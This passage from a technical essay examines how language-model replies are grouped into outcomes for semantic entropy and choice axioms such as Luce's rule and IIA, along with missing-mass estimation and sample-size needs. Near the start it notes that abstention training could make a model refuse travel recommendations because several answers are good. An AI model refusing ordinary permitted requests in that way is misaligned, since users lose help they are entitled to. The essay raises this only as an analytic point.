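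High entropy can also mean that a question has several good answers. "Which French city should I visit?" is one such question, so an entropy of 1.31 nats doesn't mean that the model is confabulating. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, trained a model to reply "I don't know the answer" to questions whose entropy exceeded a threshold. For full-sentence answers to factual questions, this reduced wrong answers by up to 30.1% compared with earlier training methods. The same training on travel questions, with a threshold of 1 nat, would teach the model to refuse to recommend a city because it had several good ones to suggest.

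Low entropy shows only that the answers concentrate on one meaning. A model that recommends Paris 99 times in 100 and Lyon otherwise has a semantic entropy of about 0.06 nats. This doesn't show that Paris is the best city to visit or that the model prefers it.

A study of choice can use the class distribution that the program estimates before it computes the entropy. This distribution gives the probability of each outcome, such as a recommendation of Nice. Counts are the best basis for it because they reflect the probabilities that produced the answers, including the effects of temperature and truncation. These settings can change how the outcomes rank. Kuhn and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.5 was best for detecting mistakes, but in the city model that temperature would put Lyon ahead of Nice.

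Semantic entropy doesn't depend on which outcome has which probability. If Nice and Lille swapped probabilities in the city model, the entropy would still be 1.31 nats. This is a problem when testing Luce's axiom, which predicts that the city model, offered only Lyon and Lille, will choose Lyon 75% of the time. A model that chose Lille 75% of the time would violate the axiom but have the same entropy, 0.56 nats. The researcher therefore has to match the classes across the two menus by city and compare their probabilities.

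## When do two answers count as the same outcome?

Matching replies by city across two menus assumes that every reply belongs to exactly one city. As Liu notes, a test of sameness sorts texts into separate classes like this, called a partition, if and only if it is an equivalence relation. This means the test must be reflexive (every answer matches itself), symmetric (if a matches b, then b matches a) and transitive (if a matches b and b matches c, then a matches c).

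The relation of being true in exactly the same circumstances has all three properties, but a program that judges entailment only approximates it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the relation behind semantic entropy as symmetric and transitive. However, Kuhn and colleagues had already acknowledged that their measured version is not strictly transitive, because their program sometimes matches answers that are not quite equivalent.

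A test can guarantee symmetry by requiring entailment in both directions, but no similar method guarantees transitivity. Requiring both directions matters because language models' judgments sometimes depend on the order of the sentences. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), 49 of 495 verdicts that one mathematical sentence contradicted another changed when the sentences were swapped.

### How the order of samples changes the classes

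Suppose a slightly lenient program compares three answers to the question about French cities: "Nice", "Nice, on the Riviera" and "The Riviera". It matches "Nice, on the Riviera" with each of the others but does not match "Nice" with "The Riviera". The standard algorithm compares each new answer only with the first member of each existing class, so the result depends on which answer appears first.

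| First to appear | Resulting classes |
|---|---|
| "Nice" | "Nice" with "Nice, on the Riviera"; "The Riviera" alone |
| "Nice, on the Riviera" | All three together |
| "The Riviera" | "The Riviera" with "Nice, on the Riviera"; "Nice" alone |

The order of the samples can also change the favourite. Suppose ten samples contain "Lyon" four times, "Nice" twice, "The Riviera" twice, and "Nice, on the Riviera" and "Paris" once each. If "Nice, on the Riviera" comes before every "Nice" and "The Riviera", the three answers form a class of five samples, which beats Lyon's four. Otherwise the Riviera classes have at most three samples each, and Lyon wins. In a random order, the Riviera wins one time in five.

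A more accurate program might not remove the problem, because any test that tolerates small differences can fail transitivity. Suppose an embedding represents three answers as arrows at angles of 0, 40 and 80 degrees, and the program matches answers whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.5. The middle answer matches both of the others, with a similarity of 0.77 to each, but the outer two don't match each other because their similarity is only 0.17.

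Several researchers avoid order dependence by linking every matching pair and treating each connected group as a class. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), a paper on getting more varied text from models, uses this rule because a language model's similarity judgements may be intransitive. *VISTA* (2026) and *HEDGE* (2025), two methods for models that accept images, use it too. In the three-answer example, the rule always puts all three answers in one class.

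However, one mistaken link can merge two large groups. If five answers recommend Lyon and five recommend Nice, the program could wrongly match any of 25 pairs. If it wrongly matches each pair 2% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false link is 1 − 0.98^25, or about 40%. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a study of the diversity of models' factual claims, adds a claim to a cluster if it matches any one member, and then has to break up the larger clusters in a separate step.

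Liu instead treats each verdict as a noisy link between two texts, which appears with one probability if they are equivalent and another if they are different. Spectral clustering then searches for groups with many links inside them and few between them, so a stray link matters less. The method needs the number of groups as an input, although cross-validation can estimate it. It also assumes that true groups exist. If "Nice, on the Riviera" lies between the other two answers, the algorithm has no correct partition to recover.

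### How accurate are the tests?

Entailment tests do well on short factual answers. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 outputs from each of their two datasets by hand, and their classifier matched these labels on 92.7% of outputs for TriviaQA and about 95% for CoQA. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports 94% accuracy in an audit where people reviewed a language model's verdicts on 100 questions with ten answers each. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), the errors in such audits mostly concern long-winded refusals to answer. At a sampling temperature of 1.5, however, many answers were nonsensical, and the accuracy of Kuhn and colleagues' classifier fell to 61%.

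Hoche and colleagues built harder cases. For example, they had a model change only the key fact in correct answers, turning "Charles Darwin" into "Alfred Wallace". The table gives average similarity scores over hundreds of pairs of each kind. A good test would score contradictory pairs low and equivalent pairs high.

| Pair | Same fact? | Usual test | Score | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
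| Correct answer and altered copy | No | Sentence encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Different answers with the same ending | No | Model's internal state | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Shortest and longest correct answers | Yes | Entailment model | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and bare answer | Yes | Entailment model | 0.27 | 0.57 |

The sentence encoder gave the equivalent answers in the last row a score of only 0.36, far below the 0.91 it gave to contradictions. A threshold can separate the two kinds of pair only if equivalent answers score higher, so no threshold works here. These results are compatible with 94% accuracy on ordinary answers, because Hoche and colleagues deliberately chose pairs with extreme differences in length or form.

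Their own encoder reads the question along with each answer. They trained it to place correct answers to the same question close together and to push correct and incorrect answers apart. Most of its advantage in detecting wrong answers came from this training. A version that never saw the question still reached an average AUROC of 0.742, compared with 0.759 for the full version and 0.68 for the best of the usual tests.

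The training recipe treats all correct answers to a question as having the same meaning. That is reasonable for "What is the capital of France?", but "Which French city should I visit?" has several good answers. If graders marked both Lyon and Nice as correct, the recipe would teach the encoder to treat them as the same outcome.

A comparison by McCabe and colleagues is closer to the problem of choice. They had GPT-4-turbo generate questions with several correct answers, giving it "Name a continent on Earth" as an example. An annotator removed duplicates and questions with only one right answer, which left 131, and GPT-4o-mini answered each of these 100 times. A person grouped the answers by meaning, and the researchers compared these groups with those from automatic methods. The table covers the questions whose answers fell into more than one group by meaning. Pairwise agreement is the share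 of answer pairs for which the method and the person agree on whether the two answers mean the same thing. Normalised mutual information measures how much information one grouping gives about the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Pairwise agreement | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment, judged by GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Entailment, judged by a small specialised model | 0.85 | 0.64 |
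| Embeddings, matching radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, matching radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.27 |

Entailment did best on most measures, though an embedding method with a well-chosen radius came close and did better on one measure that the table omits. Even the method with the best pairwise agreement disagreed with the human annotator on about one pair in seven. Because there was only one annotator, it is hard to say how many of those disagreements are the program's mistakes and how many are pairs that two people would also judge differently.

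### Answers that overlap

Suppose the test of mutual entailment were perfect, and a model answered "Lyon" with probability 0.35, "Nice" with 0.25, "The Riviera" with 0.20 and "Lyon or Nice" with 0.20. No two of these answers entail each other, so each is its own class, and "Lyon" is the most likely.

The four replies are mutually exclusive because the model gives only one of them, but a single reply can allow both Nice and Lyon. A traveller could reach Nice by following any of the last three replies, which have a total probability of 0.65, and Lyon by following the first or the last, which total 0.55. These totals sum to 1.20, so they cannot be choice probabilities for two alternatives on one menu.

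Researchers who grade factual answers have chosen different rules for answers that don't exactly match the reference. The grading instructions in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) count "X or Y" as wrong unless every candidate is right. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) accepts answers that are narrower or broader than the reference, or vague but correct. Either rule can work for grading, because graders compare each answer with the same reference.

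A rule that matches two sampled answers whenever one is broader than the other is not transitive. "Nice" and "Cannes" both match "The Riviera", but they do not match each other. *VISTA* instructs its entailment judge to ignore differences in the level of detail and then links matching answers into groups, which could put Nice and Cannes in the same group even if every pair is judged correctly.

*LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) takes another approach and lets an answer that lies between meanings belong partly to each. If "Lyon or Nice" counts half for each city, and "The Riviera" counts half for Nice and half for other resorts, Lyon and Nice both get 0.45. Raising Nice's share of "The Riviera" from 0.5 to 0.6 puts Nice ahead, at 0.47, so the favourite depends on a number the researcher has to supply.

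Overlap also makes it unclear what a smaller menu contains. If a researcher removes Lyon, the reply "Lyon or Nice" might stay because it recommends Nice, or it might go because it recommends Lyon. The attribute rule of Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer can describe choices that involve such mixed replies, but the researcher still has to decide whether they are on the menu.

### Sameness depends on the question

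Hoche and colleagues give "Charles Darwin" and a sentence saying that Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* and published it in 1859 as an equivalent pair. The short answer does not entail the date, so the entailment model is strictly correct not to match them. The two are equivalent only as answers to "Who wrote the book?". Only the longer one would be a complete answer to "Who wrote it, and when?".

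A researcher can guarantee a partition by fixing a question about the replies, such as "Which city does this reply recommend?", and having a program give each reply one label that answers it. Two replies match if they have the same label. This relation is transitive because if a and b share a label, and so do b and c, then a and c do too. The order of the samples does not matter as long as the program labels each reply separately. The program can still mislabel replies, and it needs extra labels for replies that name several cities or none.

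The question determines which replies match, but the researcher has to choose it. In the five-reply city model, "Lyon" has a probability of 0.30, "Paris" 0.25, "Nice" 0.20, "I'd go to Nice" 0.15 and "Lille" 0.10. The most probable outcome depends on which question the researcher asks about these replies.

| Question about the reply | Most likely class | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| What is its exact wording? | "Lyon" | 0.30 |
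| Which city does it recommend? | Nice | 0.35 |
| Is that city on the coast or inland? | Inland | 0.65 |
| What is the city's first letter? | L | 0.40 |

The most likely city is on the coast, but inland cities together are nearly twice as likely. If the researcher groups cities by first letter, the most likely group includes Lille, the least likely city. Grouping by first letter makes sense for solving a crossword, but not for choosing a holiday destination.

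Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most methods for measuring a model's uncertainty are forms of unsupervised clustering, and that no internal statistic can show which grouping is the true one. They also found that the methods disagree. When semantic entropy and a method based on networks of similar answers each ranked a set of science questions by uncertainty, their top tenths shared only about a quarter of their questions. The criticism also applies to studies of choice, since nothing in the probabilities favours grouping answers by city over grouping them by coast. But a study of choice can group answers to suit a purpose that comes from outside the data. For example, a study of where travellers end up can sensibly group answers by city.

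### How finely should outcomes be distinguished?

Decision theorists face a similar problem with human choices. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome describes Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. His preferences seem circular, which would violate transitivity.

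Maurice can argue that staying at home would be cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering, but not when he could have visited Rome. If these are two different outcomes, his preferences are not circular. But anyone whose preferences seem inconsistent can likewise claim that what looks like the same outcome on two menus is really two different outcomes. If that defence is always allowed, the requirement of transitivity rules out nothing.

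Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may distinguish two ways of staying at home if cowardice is a good reason for preferring one to the other, but not merely because the menus were different. This gives the axiom content again, but it requires a view about which preferences are rational.

When Broome's test is applied to a language model's replies, it is unclear whose reasons should count. A traveller has good reason to distinguish Nice from Lille, but usually none to distinguish "Nice" from "I'd go to Nice". The test therefore gives a usable partition of the replies if outcomes are what happens to the traveller. If outcomes are defined from the model's point of view, applying the test requires knowing what it would be rational for the model to prefer, which is much harder to establish.

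Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) does not tie preference to one level of detail. Earlier theories usually kept acts, states of the world and outcomes apart. Jeffrey treated everything a person can prefer as a proposition, which is true or false and can be as specific or as general as needed. "The traveller goes to Nice" and "the traveller goes to the Riviera" can both have a desirability, even though the first implies the second.

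The levels fit together through an averaging rule. If A and B cannot both be true, and P stands for the chooser's own degrees of belief, then

des(A or B) = (P(A) × des(A) + P(B) × des(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

Suppose a traveller gives Nice in sunshine a desirability of 10 and Nice in rain 2, and thinks sunshine three times as likely as rain. Going to Nice then has a desirability of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. If Lyon has a desirability of 7, Nice is better overall, although Nice in rain is worse.

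Merging two classes of answers adds their Luce weights, so the merged class can become the new favourite just because it is bigger. Under Jeffrey's rule, however, a merged proposition's desirability always lies between those of its parts, so it is never better than its best part.

### Do tone, length and frankness belong to the outcome?

Jeffrey's propositions also help separate what a reply recommends from the fact that the model gave it. "Nice" and "I guess Nice" recommend the same city, but "the model replied 'Nice'" and "the model replied 'I guess Nice'" are different propositions. If a model chooses its own reply, we may leave out part of its choice when we count replies with the same meaning as one outcome.

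Kuhn and colleagues argue that two answers should count as the same outcome when they mean the same thing. People who use a model to answer questions, summarise texts or make decisions almost always care about the content, and reordering the words without changing the content makes no difference to them. Wording also varies for reasons that have little to do with any preference, such as how often a phrase appeared in the training text. If a difference in tone makes two answers different outcomes, it is hard to say why a difference in punctuation should not, and every string could end up as its own outcome.

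Training can reward brevity, politeness or candour directly, so a model may be more consistent in how it answers than in what it recommends. Some clustering methods deliberately remove information about how a model answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instructs a model to ignore hedging, so that a reply beginning "I guess Paris" is grouped with one that states the capital outright. This is sensible for finding out which capital the model names, but useless for measuring how frank it is.

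An invented distribution shows what can go wrong if the classes ignore tone.

| City | Frank reply | Hedged reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Nice | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The model recommends Lyon and Nice equally often, so it seems to have no favourite. It hedges in 80% of its replies, and 80% of its frank replies recommend Lyon. Suppose a researcher now permits only frank replies, and the model follows Luce's rule for the four combinations of city and tone. The odds of Lyon against Nice rise from 1:1 to 4:1. A researcher who counted only cities would report a violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), although both cities were on the menu throughout and the model obeyed the axiom for the four combinations.

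The researcher can use the data to help decide whether to include tone. If the odds between cities are the same in frank and hedged replies, the researcher can ignore tone when studying cities, because under Luce's rule removing one tone leaves those odds unchanged. If the odds differ, as they do in the table, the researcher must either keep the same range of tones in every menu or treat each combination of city and tone as a separate outcome. The same check works for length. The researcher still has to decide which features to check, but doesn't need a view on whether the model has preferences about tone.

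### Can a later choice of classes rescue an axiom?

A researcher who chooses the classes after seeing the data can make Luce's axiom fit any results, for example by merging outcomes. Suppose the probabilities under an unrestricted prompt are 0.30 for Lyon, 0.25 for Paris, 0.35 for Nice and 0.10 for Lille, and a second prompt permits only Lyon, Nice and Lille. Luce's axiom then predicts probabilities of about 0.40, 0.47 and 0.13.

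Suppose the model instead chooses Lyon with probability 0.40, Nice with 0.20 and Lille with 0.40. The odds of Nice against Lille have fallen from 3.5:1 to 1:2, so the axiom fails. But if Nice and Lille form a single class, its free probability is 0.45, and the odds of Lyon against it are 2:3 on both menus, so the violation disappears.

Merging answers always works if it goes far enough. With only two classes, the only menu that offers a choice contains both, so there is no smaller menu to compare it with. There are also many ways to merge. Four cities can be grouped in 15 ways and ten cities in 115,975, so a researcher has many chances to find a grouping that fits by luck.

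The opposite approach is to split outcomes, as Maurice does. If the researcher treats "Lyon when Paris is available" and "Lyon when Paris is not available" as different alternatives, and splits every other city in the same way, the two menus have no alternatives in common. Every overlapping cycle then stays inside one menu, so the General Product Rule of Alós-Ferrer and Mihm holds automatically. So does the weaker condition that adding an option never raises the probability of an old one, and any other axiom that only restricts how choices from different menus relate.

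A later regrouping can still be reasonable if it has an independent justification. Debreu's traveller violates IIA when each vehicle counts as a separate option, but not when the options are simply bus and train. The buses are interchangeable, which is a good reason to group them. By contrast, nobody had a reason to group Nice with Lille before seeing that the choices would then satisfy IIA.

Some methods for detecting wrong answers already decide which answers count as the same by what gives the best results. *HEDGE* automatically tunes the similarity threshold that sets the size of its clusters to maximise AUROC. Hoche and colleagues found that raising their threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would have improved one score from 0.724 to 0.751, but they kept 0.5 to avoid tuning the method on its own test. Tuning is a serious problem when the aim is to test an axiom and the threshold decides whether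 it holds, but less of a problem when the aim is to detect mistakes and the result can be checked on fresh questions.

Setting aside half of the replies for testing would help a study of choice catch classes that fit only by chance, but it would not catch the merger of Nice and Lille. That class would pass again on fresh replies to the same two prompts, because its odds against Lyon really are the same on both menus. A better check is a menu that wasn't used to choose the classes. With the merged class, Luce's rule predicts that a model offered Paris, Nice and Lille will choose Paris with probability 0.25/0.70, or about 36%. If the class was merely invented to fit the other two menus, there is no reason to expect that figure.

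## How much of the answer space does a sample show?

A sample of replies usually contains only some of the possible classes of answers, however a researcher defines them. If a class has probability p, n independent replies all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. For example, if a model recommends a city one time in twenty, ten replies all miss it with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60.

| Probability of the class | Missing from 10 samples | Missing from 100 | Missing from 1,000 |
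|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60% | 0.6% | Almost never |
| 0.01 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The same formula shows how common an answer could be without appearing in the sample. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians use as a 95% upper bound. If Lille is absent from 1,000 replies, its probability is probably below 0.003. For ten replies, the approximation is rough and the exact bound is 0.26, so a city that a model recommends a quarter of the time could still be absent.

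This bound applies to a single city that the researcher named in advance. A sample can miss many rarer cities at once, and their combined probability can be substantial. If a thousand cities each had a probability of 0.0002, a sample of 1,000 replies would miss about 820 of them, and those 820 would have a combined probability of about 16%.

### The Good–Turing estimate

The total probability of all the unseen classes is known as the missing mass. The standard way to estimate it goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. As *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts, Good had worked on the problem with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. The estimate is

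missing mass ≈ f1/n,

where f1 is the number of classes that appear exactly once in n samples.

Suppose ten replies recommend Nice four times, Lyon three times, and Paris, Lille and Marseille once each. Three cities appear once, so the estimated missing mass is 3/10. The next reply has roughly a 30% chance of recommending a city that isn't in the sample.

To see why this works, take one reply out of the sample and check whether its city appears among the other nine. It doesn't if the reply is the only one to recommend that city, so f1/n is the share of replies that would have been new to the rest. More precisely, a class with probability p appears exactly once in n samples with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Adding this up over all classes and dividing by n gives

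sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1) over all classes,

which is the average missing mass after n − 1 samples. *Forking* (2026) gives the same identity for the possible continuations of a text. The estimate is therefore one sample out of date, and McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, put the resulting bias at no more than 1/n.

The estimate from a single small sample can be much further off. In the five-reply city model, the missing mass after ten samples averages 0.062 and the Good–Turing estimate averages 0.077. In the ten replies used earlier to illustrate semantic entropy, all four cities appeared and only Lille appeared just once, so the estimate is 0.1 although the true missing mass is zero. The missing mass also varies from sample to sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that it exceeds its average by more than ε with probability at most exp(−nε²). For ε = 0.1, this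 limit is 0.90 with ten samples, which is too high to be useful, but 0.00005 with 1,000.

Grouping mistakes also affect the estimate. If a program wrongly puts one of the four Nice replies in a class of its own, f1 rises to 4 and the estimated missing mass rises to 0.4. Grouping texts by form can leave paraphrases in separate classes, which inflates f1, so *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) treats estimates as upper bounds when its program groups texts this way.

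### How many classes are there?

A missing mass of 0.3 could come from one unseen city or from a thousand. Ecologists face this problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest, and linguists have faced it when estimating the size of a vocabulary. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted treated Shakespeare's writings as a sample and concluded that he probably knew at least 35,000 words that don't appear in them.

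McCabe and colleagues applied such methods to language models. If k classes appear in n samples, the Good–Turing estimate of the total number is

kn / (n − f1).

For the ten replies with five cities, this gives 50/7, or about 7.1. The calculation assumes that unseen classes are on average as probable as seen ones, but they are usually rarer, so the true number tends to be higher. The formula is undefined when every class appears only once, because it then divides by zero.

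McCabe and colleagues combined it with a second estimate, which treats the replies as points in a network. The strength of each link is an entailment model's probability that the two replies entail each other. The estimate is the sum of max(0, 1 − λ(i)), where λ(i) are the eigenvalues of the network's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes the links. This sum equals the number of groups of replies when the groups are cleanly separated, and may not be a whole number when some replies are partly alike. The hybrid method uses the larger of the two estimates, or the network estimate alone if every class appears only once.

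In *Mind the Unseen Mass*, Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared such estimates with the number of classes found in 100 samples, using four models and five question-answering datasets. With ten samples, counting the classes was off by 3.65 on average, and the Good–Turing estimate by 3.30. Their own method, which also combines Good–Turing with a network of similar replies, was off by 3.01. With 50 samples, it was still off by 1.14 on average.

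A hundred samples don't reveal the true number of possible answers either. An untruncated model has some chance of naming any town in France, or a town that doesn't exist. For an open question, there may be no finite total to estimate. Ma and Yang (2025), in *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms*, point out that an infinite list of classes can be statistically indistinguishable from a finite one in which the rarest classes are merged, if the combined probability of those classes is far below 1/n, where n is the sample size. These methods are best understood as estimating how many classes are common enough to matter at a given sample size.

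### Correcting entropy for unseen answers

To correct the low entropy estimates that small samples tend to give, McCabe and colleagues first multiply each class's share by k/S, where S is the estimated number of classes, to leave room for the classes they haven't seen. They then divide each class's contribution to the entropy by the chance that the class would appear at all. If q is a class's reduced share, the corrected entropy is

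−(sum of q × log q / (1 − (1 − q)^n) over the k observed classes).

In the sample with five cities, suppose the Good–Turing estimate is the larger one, so k/S is 0.7. Nice's share falls from 0.40 to 0.28, and the share of each city that appeared once falls from 0.10 to 0.07. A city with probability 0.07 has only about a 52% chance of appearing in ten samples, so for each one seen there is probably another that the sample missed. Each such city's contribution to the entropy therefore almost doubles. The entropy rises from 1.42 to 1.81 nats.

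To test the correction, McCabe and colleagues compared results from ten samples with a reference value computed from 100 samples and their token probabilities. They used five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four datasets, including their 131 questions with several correct answers. The table gives the mean squared error on those questions, which most resemble a choice among cities.

| Model | Plain shares | Good–Turing correction | Hybrid correction |
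|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Mistral v0.3 (7B) | 1.71 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Phi-3.5 (3.8B) | 1.91 | 1.58 | 0.73 |

The hybrid correction had the smallest error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, but it can overestimate the entropy. On three questions, Gemma 3 gave only two different answers in 100 attempts, but the rare one happened to appear among the first ten, and the corrected entropy was about ten times too high. In the five-reply city model, the Good–Turing correction raises the entropy of the earlier ten-reply sample from 1.28 to 1.45 nats, although the true value is 1.31.

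No estimator of entropy is unbiased in every case. McCabe and Huang choose a value m for the missing mass, the total probability of the unseen classes, so that the average missing mass implied by m is also m. In simulations with ten samples from 20 to 50 equally likely classes, this reduced the typical error from 1.39 to 0.49. When they used entropy to detect wrong answers from language models, however, their method scored almost the same as four other corrections.

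Ma and Yang start from an unlabelled histogram, which records how often classes appeared but not which classes they were. In the five-city sample, three classes appeared once, one appeared three times and one appeared four times. Their method searches for the distribution of class probabilities that makes these counts most likely, without assuming any particular shape for it. It treats the number of times a class with probability r appears as a Poisson variable with mean nr, and includes unseen classes as counts of zero. The estimated entropy is then the number of classes times the average of −r log r.

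Ma and Yang tried the new estimate on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets, with 200 questions for each combination and ten answers per question. They used it to predict instability, counting a question as a hallucination if 50 further answers differed too much, on average, from an answer generated at low temperature. The new estimate had the highest AUROC in 9 of the 12 combinations, but it never beat the plain shares by more than 0.015. They call the improvement moderate and attribute this to the small number of answers. In this test, they fixed the number of classes at 25, or 2.5 times the number of answers, instead of estimating it.

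### What token probabilities add

A researcher who can read token probabilities can calculate how likely an answer is without sampling it. For example, multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in "Lille" gives the probability of that reply, even if it is one in a billion.

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) uses a medical example in which the possible replies are "urgent review" (0.45), "immediate escalation" (0.15), "routine follow-up" (0.25), "insufficient information" (0.10) and anything else (0.05). "Urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing, so that meaning has a probability of at least 0.60. Even if all the unlisted replies also had this meaning, the total could not exceed 0.65. Known strings thus give a lower bound on the probability of their own meaning and an upper bound on the probability of every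 other meaning. The bounds are tight only if the list covers nearly all the probability.

Token probabilities help much less if the researcher looks them up only for strings already sampled. McCabe and colleagues found that this method underestimated entropy by about as much as using counts did. The lower bounds that Ciosek and colleagues use extract more information from the same strings. Their program also keeps a range of possible values for the number of classes, and it can continue sampling until its entropy estimate is precise enough, so questions with more varied answers get more samples.

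None of this is possible when a company withholds token probabilities, and it is harder when a model reasons before it answers.

### Never or rarely?

Luce's theorem requires every alternative to have a positive probability, but a sample can't confirm this for an answer it doesn't contain. If Lille is absent from 1,000 replies, its probability could be 0.002, 10^(−10) or zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes the same difficulty for behaviour on randomly chosen prompts, where a sample usually can't distinguish a probability of 10^(−10) from one of 10^(−20) because it almost always contains no cases of either.

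*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model may respond safely throughout a small trial but reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. A behaviour that occurs once in ten million requests would probably not appear in a test of 10,000, but would occur about 100 times in a billion.

For an untruncated model, positivity follows from the softmax formula. A researcher who doesn't know whether the operator truncates unlikely tokens has to assume positivity.

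Treating an unseen answer as impossible can make a model that follows Luce's rule appear to violate it. Suppose such a model recommends Lyon with probability 0.30 and Lille with probability 0.05. Offered only those two cities, it will choose Lille one time in seven. Ten free replies will probably not mention Lille. A researcher who took this to mean that Lille had zero probability would conclude that the model never recommends Lille in free replies but sometimes chooses it over Lyon, which no set of Luce weights allows.

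### How many samples does a test of IIA need?

Answers that do appear can still be too rare for a test. If two answers have probabilities p and q, the standard error of the logarithm of their estimated odds is approximately

√((1/p + 1/q)/n).

If two answers each have a 1% probability, a researcher who draws 1,000 samples expects to see each one about ten times. The standard error of the estimated log odds between them is then about 0.45, so the estimated odds could easily be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.4, even though the true odds are one to one.

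To test independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the researcher compares these odds with the odds on a shorter menu. Suppose the odds on the shorter menu are already known precisely, and differ from the free odds by a factor r. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the researcher needs about

n = 7.85 × (1/p + 1/q) / (log r)²

free answers.

| Change in the odds | Lyon (0.30) against Lille (0.10) | Two answers at 0.01 each |
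|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 220 | 3,300 |
| Factor of 1.5 | 640 | 9,500 |
| Factor of 1.2 | 3,100 | 47,000 |
| Factor of 1.1 | 12,000 | 170,000 |

About 10,000 free answers are therefore a reasonable minimum for comparing two answers with a probability of 1% each, and would reveal only fairly large violations. At 0.1% each, the same test needs ten times as many. If the next-token probabilities are available and each answer is a single token, the researcher can calculate the odds exactly without sampling.

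Choosing rare answers because they appeared in the sample biases their estimated probabilities upward. An answer with a probability of 0.01 has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of ten replies, and when it does, its share is at least 0.1, which is at least ten times too high. Luce's rule would then seem to predict far more choices of that answer on a shorter menu than the model makes. The researcher can avoid this bias by picking the answers from one batch of replies and estimating their probabilities from another.

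Testing for independence of irrelevant alternatives also takes more samples when there are more menus. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) proves that a test able to catch any sizeable violation needs a number of samples at least proportional to √d, where d is the sum of the sizes of all the menus. If the menus are all the possible subsets of a list of options, lengthening the list from 20 to 40 options multiplies this minimum by about 1,400. If the menus are only pairs, the minimum grows in proportion to the number of options, so it roughly doubles. A workable test of free answers would therefore fix a few short menus in advance and fill them with answers that the model gives often.

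## Is the likeliest answer the one the model prefers?

The answers a model gives most often are the easiest to test, but they may not be the ones it likes best. Assuming that they are is similar to how economists infer people's preferences from their choices. If a diner keeps ordering pasta when soup is available, economists conclude that the diner prefers pasta, without asking how the diner feels about it.

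The same reasoning suits a language model in several ways. Under Luce's rule, an answer's weight is proportional to its probability, so ranking answers by probability also ranks them by weight. Buchanan and Foster similarly read a token's logit as its utility. A free answer has no label or place on a list that could bias the choice. Developers also train chatbots on human ratings, which makes well-rated answers more likely, so the probabilities partly reflect the raters' judgement of which answers are good.

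If "prefers" means only "gives most often", the likeliest answer is the preferred one by definition. The claim can be tested only if the preference also affects some other behaviour. For example, a model that prefers Lyon to Lille should also tend to pick Lyon when offered the two, or rate it as the better suggestion.

### Familiar answers and endorsed answers

The main objection is that an answer can be likely just because it is familiar. A model that has learned to predict text gives high probabilities to whatever people often write. Part of the problem is surface form competition between phrases with the same meaning, such as "heart attack" and the much rarer "myocardial infarction". Grouping answers by meaning solves that part, but familiar answers are also likelier than unfamiliar ones with different meanings. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and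 colleagues, 2026) uses the example of asking a model to name a noble gas. Seven elements are correct, but nobody would expect the model to answer "oganesson", a rare artificial element, as often as "helium".

A model can answer no when asked whether its own most likely answer is correct. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *RankAlign* that the small model Gemma-2-2B gave "fruit" the highest probability as the next word after "Olives are a kind of", but answered no when asked whether olives are fruit. It answered yes when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but gave "mammal" a fairly low probability after "A poodle is a kind of".

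Length matters too, since every extra token lowers a string's probability. In one example from the 2026 paper, the instruction was to write an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. A short email with too few placeholders was more probable than a longer one that followed the instruction.

Researchers call a model the generator when it produces answers and the validator when it judges them. The disagreement between the two is the generator-validator gap.

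### How belief and frequency combine

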